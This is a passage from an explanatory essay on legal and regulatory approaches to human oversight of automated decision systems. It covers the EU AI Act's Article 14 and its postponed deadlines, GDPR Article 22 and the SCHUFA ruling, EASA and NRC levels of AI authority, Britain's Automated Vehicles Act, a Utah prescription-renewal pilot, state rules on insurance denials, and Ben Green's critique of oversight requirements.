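| 4(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that advice can be wrong after months of good advice |
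| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "90 per cent" is the chance of an overload or the load on the line |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Choose a different remedy, or switch the line back |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halt it without leaving a switching sequence half finished |

The clause on automation bias requires only awareness, and the experiments with AI advice give little reason to think that awareness alone would prevent the bias. The stop clause relies on the existence of a safe state. A train can usually brake, but if a grid AI stops while a line is overloading, the overload remains. Article 14 also sets no minimum time for an override, so it is unclear whether a veto window too short for the operator to check the remedy would count as effective oversight.

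*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) says that regulators have no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough, and that developing tests for either will be complex. Article 26 helps a little by requiring deployers, the organisations that use the AI, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company that gave its staff six seconds to check each action might struggle to show that it had supported them.

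Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, has a stricter rule. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks matter because if each person would wrongly confirm 10 per cent of false matches (an invented figure), the pair would confirm only 1 per cent if their errors were independent, but still 10 per cent if the second person copied the first. The requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

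### Postponed duties

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by product safety laws. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. EU lawmakers cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

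A system already in use when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption gives organisations a reason to install systems early and then avoid major changes, even ones that would improve oversight.

The 2026 amendments also narrowed what counts as a "safety component", which helps determine whether infrastructure software is high-risk. The classification depends on whether the provider intends the system to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant only to assist users or optimise performance doesn't count. A supplier that sells a grid tool for reducing congestion costs might avoid the duties for high-risk systems, while one that sells similar software for preventing dangerous overloads would be more likely to face them.

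The delay also affects people subject to AI decisions. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to decisions that significantly affect them. According to slides on the proposal published by the Council of the EU, Article 86 depends on the rules for classifying high-risk systems, which the amendment also postponed.

### When a score counts as the decision

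The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

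An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having a person take the last step. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions.

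The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU also found that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA, the credit agency, would not have to explain its scoring and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to do so. The judges described Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected doesn't invoke it.

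The judges therefore looked at the score's real influence as well as the bank's formal authority. The legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on a finding of fact about how lenders behaved. Suppose one bank refuses 98 per cent of applicants with low scores and another refuses 60 per cent after looking at their circumstances. The score probably counts as the decision at the first bank, but this is much less clear at the second. If only influence matters, a bank could weaken the case against it by ignoring the score at random, even though doing so would help nobody.

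The European Commission proposed weakening Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its wider reform of digital law. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise between the member states later dropped the change. The regulation adopted in July amended the AI Act but not the GDPR.

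Article 22 covers automated decisions about individuals, so it doesn't apply to an AI that switches power lines. In infrastructure, the division of authority depends more on safety regulators.

### Levels of AI in aviation

In its March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes three main levels of AI, based on the authority the AI has. Level 1 is decision support, where the AI provides information or suggests actions, but the user makes every decision and carries out every action.

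Authority starts to shift from the user to the AI at EASA's Level 2, where the AI can choose and carry out actions while the user oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 2A (cooperation), the AI works towards the user's goal under a fixed division of tasks. At Level 2B (collaboration), the user and the AI share an understanding of the situation and can divide the work differently as it changes. The user remains accountable for the operation at both levels.

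At Level 3, the AI has full authority. A person monitors it remotely at Level 3A, and no user is involved at Level 3B. EASA accepts that accountability may have to change at Level 3, but considers it unaffected at Levels 1 and 2. The Level 2 claim is questionable, because an AI might act faster than a user can judge whether to override it.

The type and amount of evidence EASA expects depend on the level of AI and on how serious a failure would be. Every application needs a full analysis of its safety, security and ethics. Developers must also show that their training data represents real operations, that the model copes with cases it hasn't seen, and that users get explanations in time to use them. For Level 2 AI, EASA adds guidance on how people and AI work as a team.

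The concept paper also limits where AI can be used, regardless of how much human oversight there is. EASA will initially accept AI trained on labelled examples only in parts that don't need the strictest software and hardware assurance. For aircraft, this excludes parts that need either of the two highest levels, which normally apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. A learning system that decided whether to abort a take-off near V1 would almost certainly be excluded, even though Inagaki's model most strongly supports machine authority there. Inagaki's argument depends on knowing how often the machine is wrong, and EASA doesn't yet accept the available methods of showing this for such critical uses.

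In a September paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 for automation that processes information without direct contact with the user or any link to decisions. It also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". Regulators should ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions, which is a better question than whether an override button exists. They would need simulator trials or service records to answer it.

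None of this is yet a complete set of binding rules. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to each part of aviation. EASA's September paper still describes the 2025 specifications as a proposal and doesn't mention the second one. In June, EASA (2026) published its first guidance on Level 3, also as a draft, and took comments until 12 August. Until final rules exist, EASA can set special conditions for individual projects. It had already used its concept papers to do this by 2023, when it published its current AI roadmap.

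### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out its own levels in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023). They look similar to EASA's but combine authority and safety in one scale. Level 1, "insight", covers AI that wouldn't affect a plant's safety, security or control. At Level 2, "collaboration", AI recommendations could affect them, but a person checks and carries out each one. At Level 3, "operation", the AI decides and acts under human supervision, and at Level 4 it decides and acts without human intervention.

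| Who decides and acts | EASA | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| The person, with advice from the AI | Levels 1A and 1B | Level 1 if safety isn't affected, Level 2 if it could be |
| The AI, with a person who can override it | Levels 2A and 2B | Level 3 |
| The AI, monitored remotely | Level 3A | Level 3 |
| The AI alone | Level 3B | Level 4 |

"Collaboration" therefore means decision support to the NRC and shared authority to EASA. A supplier to both industries could cause confusion by using the word without defining it.

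The NRC's scale is a planning tool and doesn't authorise anything. Binding federal rules allow only licensed operators to manipulate the controls of today's power reactors. But reactors also have protection systems that shut them down automatically when measurements cross set limits. These systems follow fixed rules and usually have a safe action available, as Auto GCAS does. For decades, regulators have accepted machines that act alone in nuclear plants on a narrow task that engineers can test thoroughly.

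### Moving responsibility along with authority

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets a machine drive without anyone watching the road. The government can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself legally and at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. An authorised company is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself, but still has duties such as insuring it.

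Under the Act, a car that needs the user to take over must give a warning they will notice and enough time to respond, and must keep driving safely in the meantime. The user keeps their immunity during this period, which avoids the situation in the blame studies, where a car suddenly handed over control and people blamed the driver for the crash. A user who hasn't taken over by the end of the period loses the immunity, so users can't safely go to sleep.

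The company faces its own penalties rather than simply taking the driver's place in court. It can be fined or lose its authorisation, and it can face criminal charges if it gives regulators false safety information. Under a 2018 law, the vehicle's insurer pays people injured when the car is driving itself and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to prove a software defect before being paid. The government plans to start operating the whole system in the second half of 2027.

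Utah has tried something similar on a smaller scale in medicine. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for long-term conditions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes riskier groups such as controlled painkillers. The AI can pass uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI could act alone in that class.

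That review would catch frequent errors but could easily miss rare ones. If the AI made a dangerous mistake in one renewal in 500, there would be a 61 per cent chance of seeing none in 250 reviews. Even if all 250 were free of dangerous mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.2 per cent. Continuing to check a random sample would be more informative than stopping at 250.

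Doctronic said it had taken out malpractice insurance covering the AI. This moves liability towards the company that gains authority, but less clearly than the British law does. An insurance policy compensates injured patients within its terms, but doesn't settle whether the company, a supervising doctor or the pharmacy was at fault.

### Reserving denials of care for clinicians

Several US states take the opposite approach when health insurers decide whether treatment is medically necessary. Since January 2025, California has required a physician or another qualified health professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on these grounds. Texas went further in September 2025 by barring automated systems from making such a decision even "partly". Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial personally since July 2026.

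These laws let insurers use software to approve treatment. This makes sense if a wrong denial is worse for the patient than a wrong approval, which mainly costs the insurer money. In Utah's pilot, a wrong approval is the worse error because it can give someone a dangerous drug, while a wrong refusal sends the case to a doctor. Utah still lets the AI approve renewals, so the pilot's safety depends more on the AI's accuracy and on which medicines the state excludes.

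Requiring a clinician to sign off on a denial doesn't guarantee that the clinician reviews the case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software had flagged them. Cigna disputed the account and said that the process sped up payment for routine treatment. Arizona's requirement of independent medical judgement addresses this problem better than a rule about who signs, but to enforce it, regulators would have to check how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software.

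### Do oversight duties ask for the impossible?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that required some form of human oversight. He argued that they rely on people to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people mostly can't do. He also argued that the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person overseeing it, and that person then takes the blame when the system fails.

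Green proposes an alternative he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval. This would put the burden of proof on the agency and stop it from relying on untested human oversight.

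His criticism is strong when people approve a stream of cases under time pressure, but weaker when they have time and better evidence. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists prevented more than a thousand unnecessary recalls by discussing cases, although they may also have dismissed some cancers. His remedy also has problems. An agency may lack the expertise to run good tests, public reviewers may approve a bad system, and test results from before launch can become outdated when the model or workload changes.

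Even if people are poor at spotting errors, one reason to also keep a human involved is so that people can challenge decisions. A challenger tells the reviewer where to look and may bring facts that the software never had. Some of the bank staff already knew why a refusal was wrong and lacked only the authority to reopen the case. A law can give staff that authority much more easily than it can make them constantly vigilant.

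Another reason is dignity, since many people feel that a decision about their job, home or freedom should come from someone who can listen to them, even if a machine would be equally accurate. Requiring a named person to give reasons also makes it harder for an organisation to blame its software. Both benefits are largely lost if the reviewer only repeats the software's score, and the named person may become the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

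Green's proposal is compatible with these duties because a law can require evidence before an organisation uses an AI and still give people a human reviewer afterwards. The AI Act could partly do this without new legislation, since the technical standards for high-risk systems are late and could still require providers to test whether typical overseers, working at a realistic pace, catch planted errors. Under the present wording of Article 14, a provider might try to comply just by providing a warning about automation bias and a stop button.
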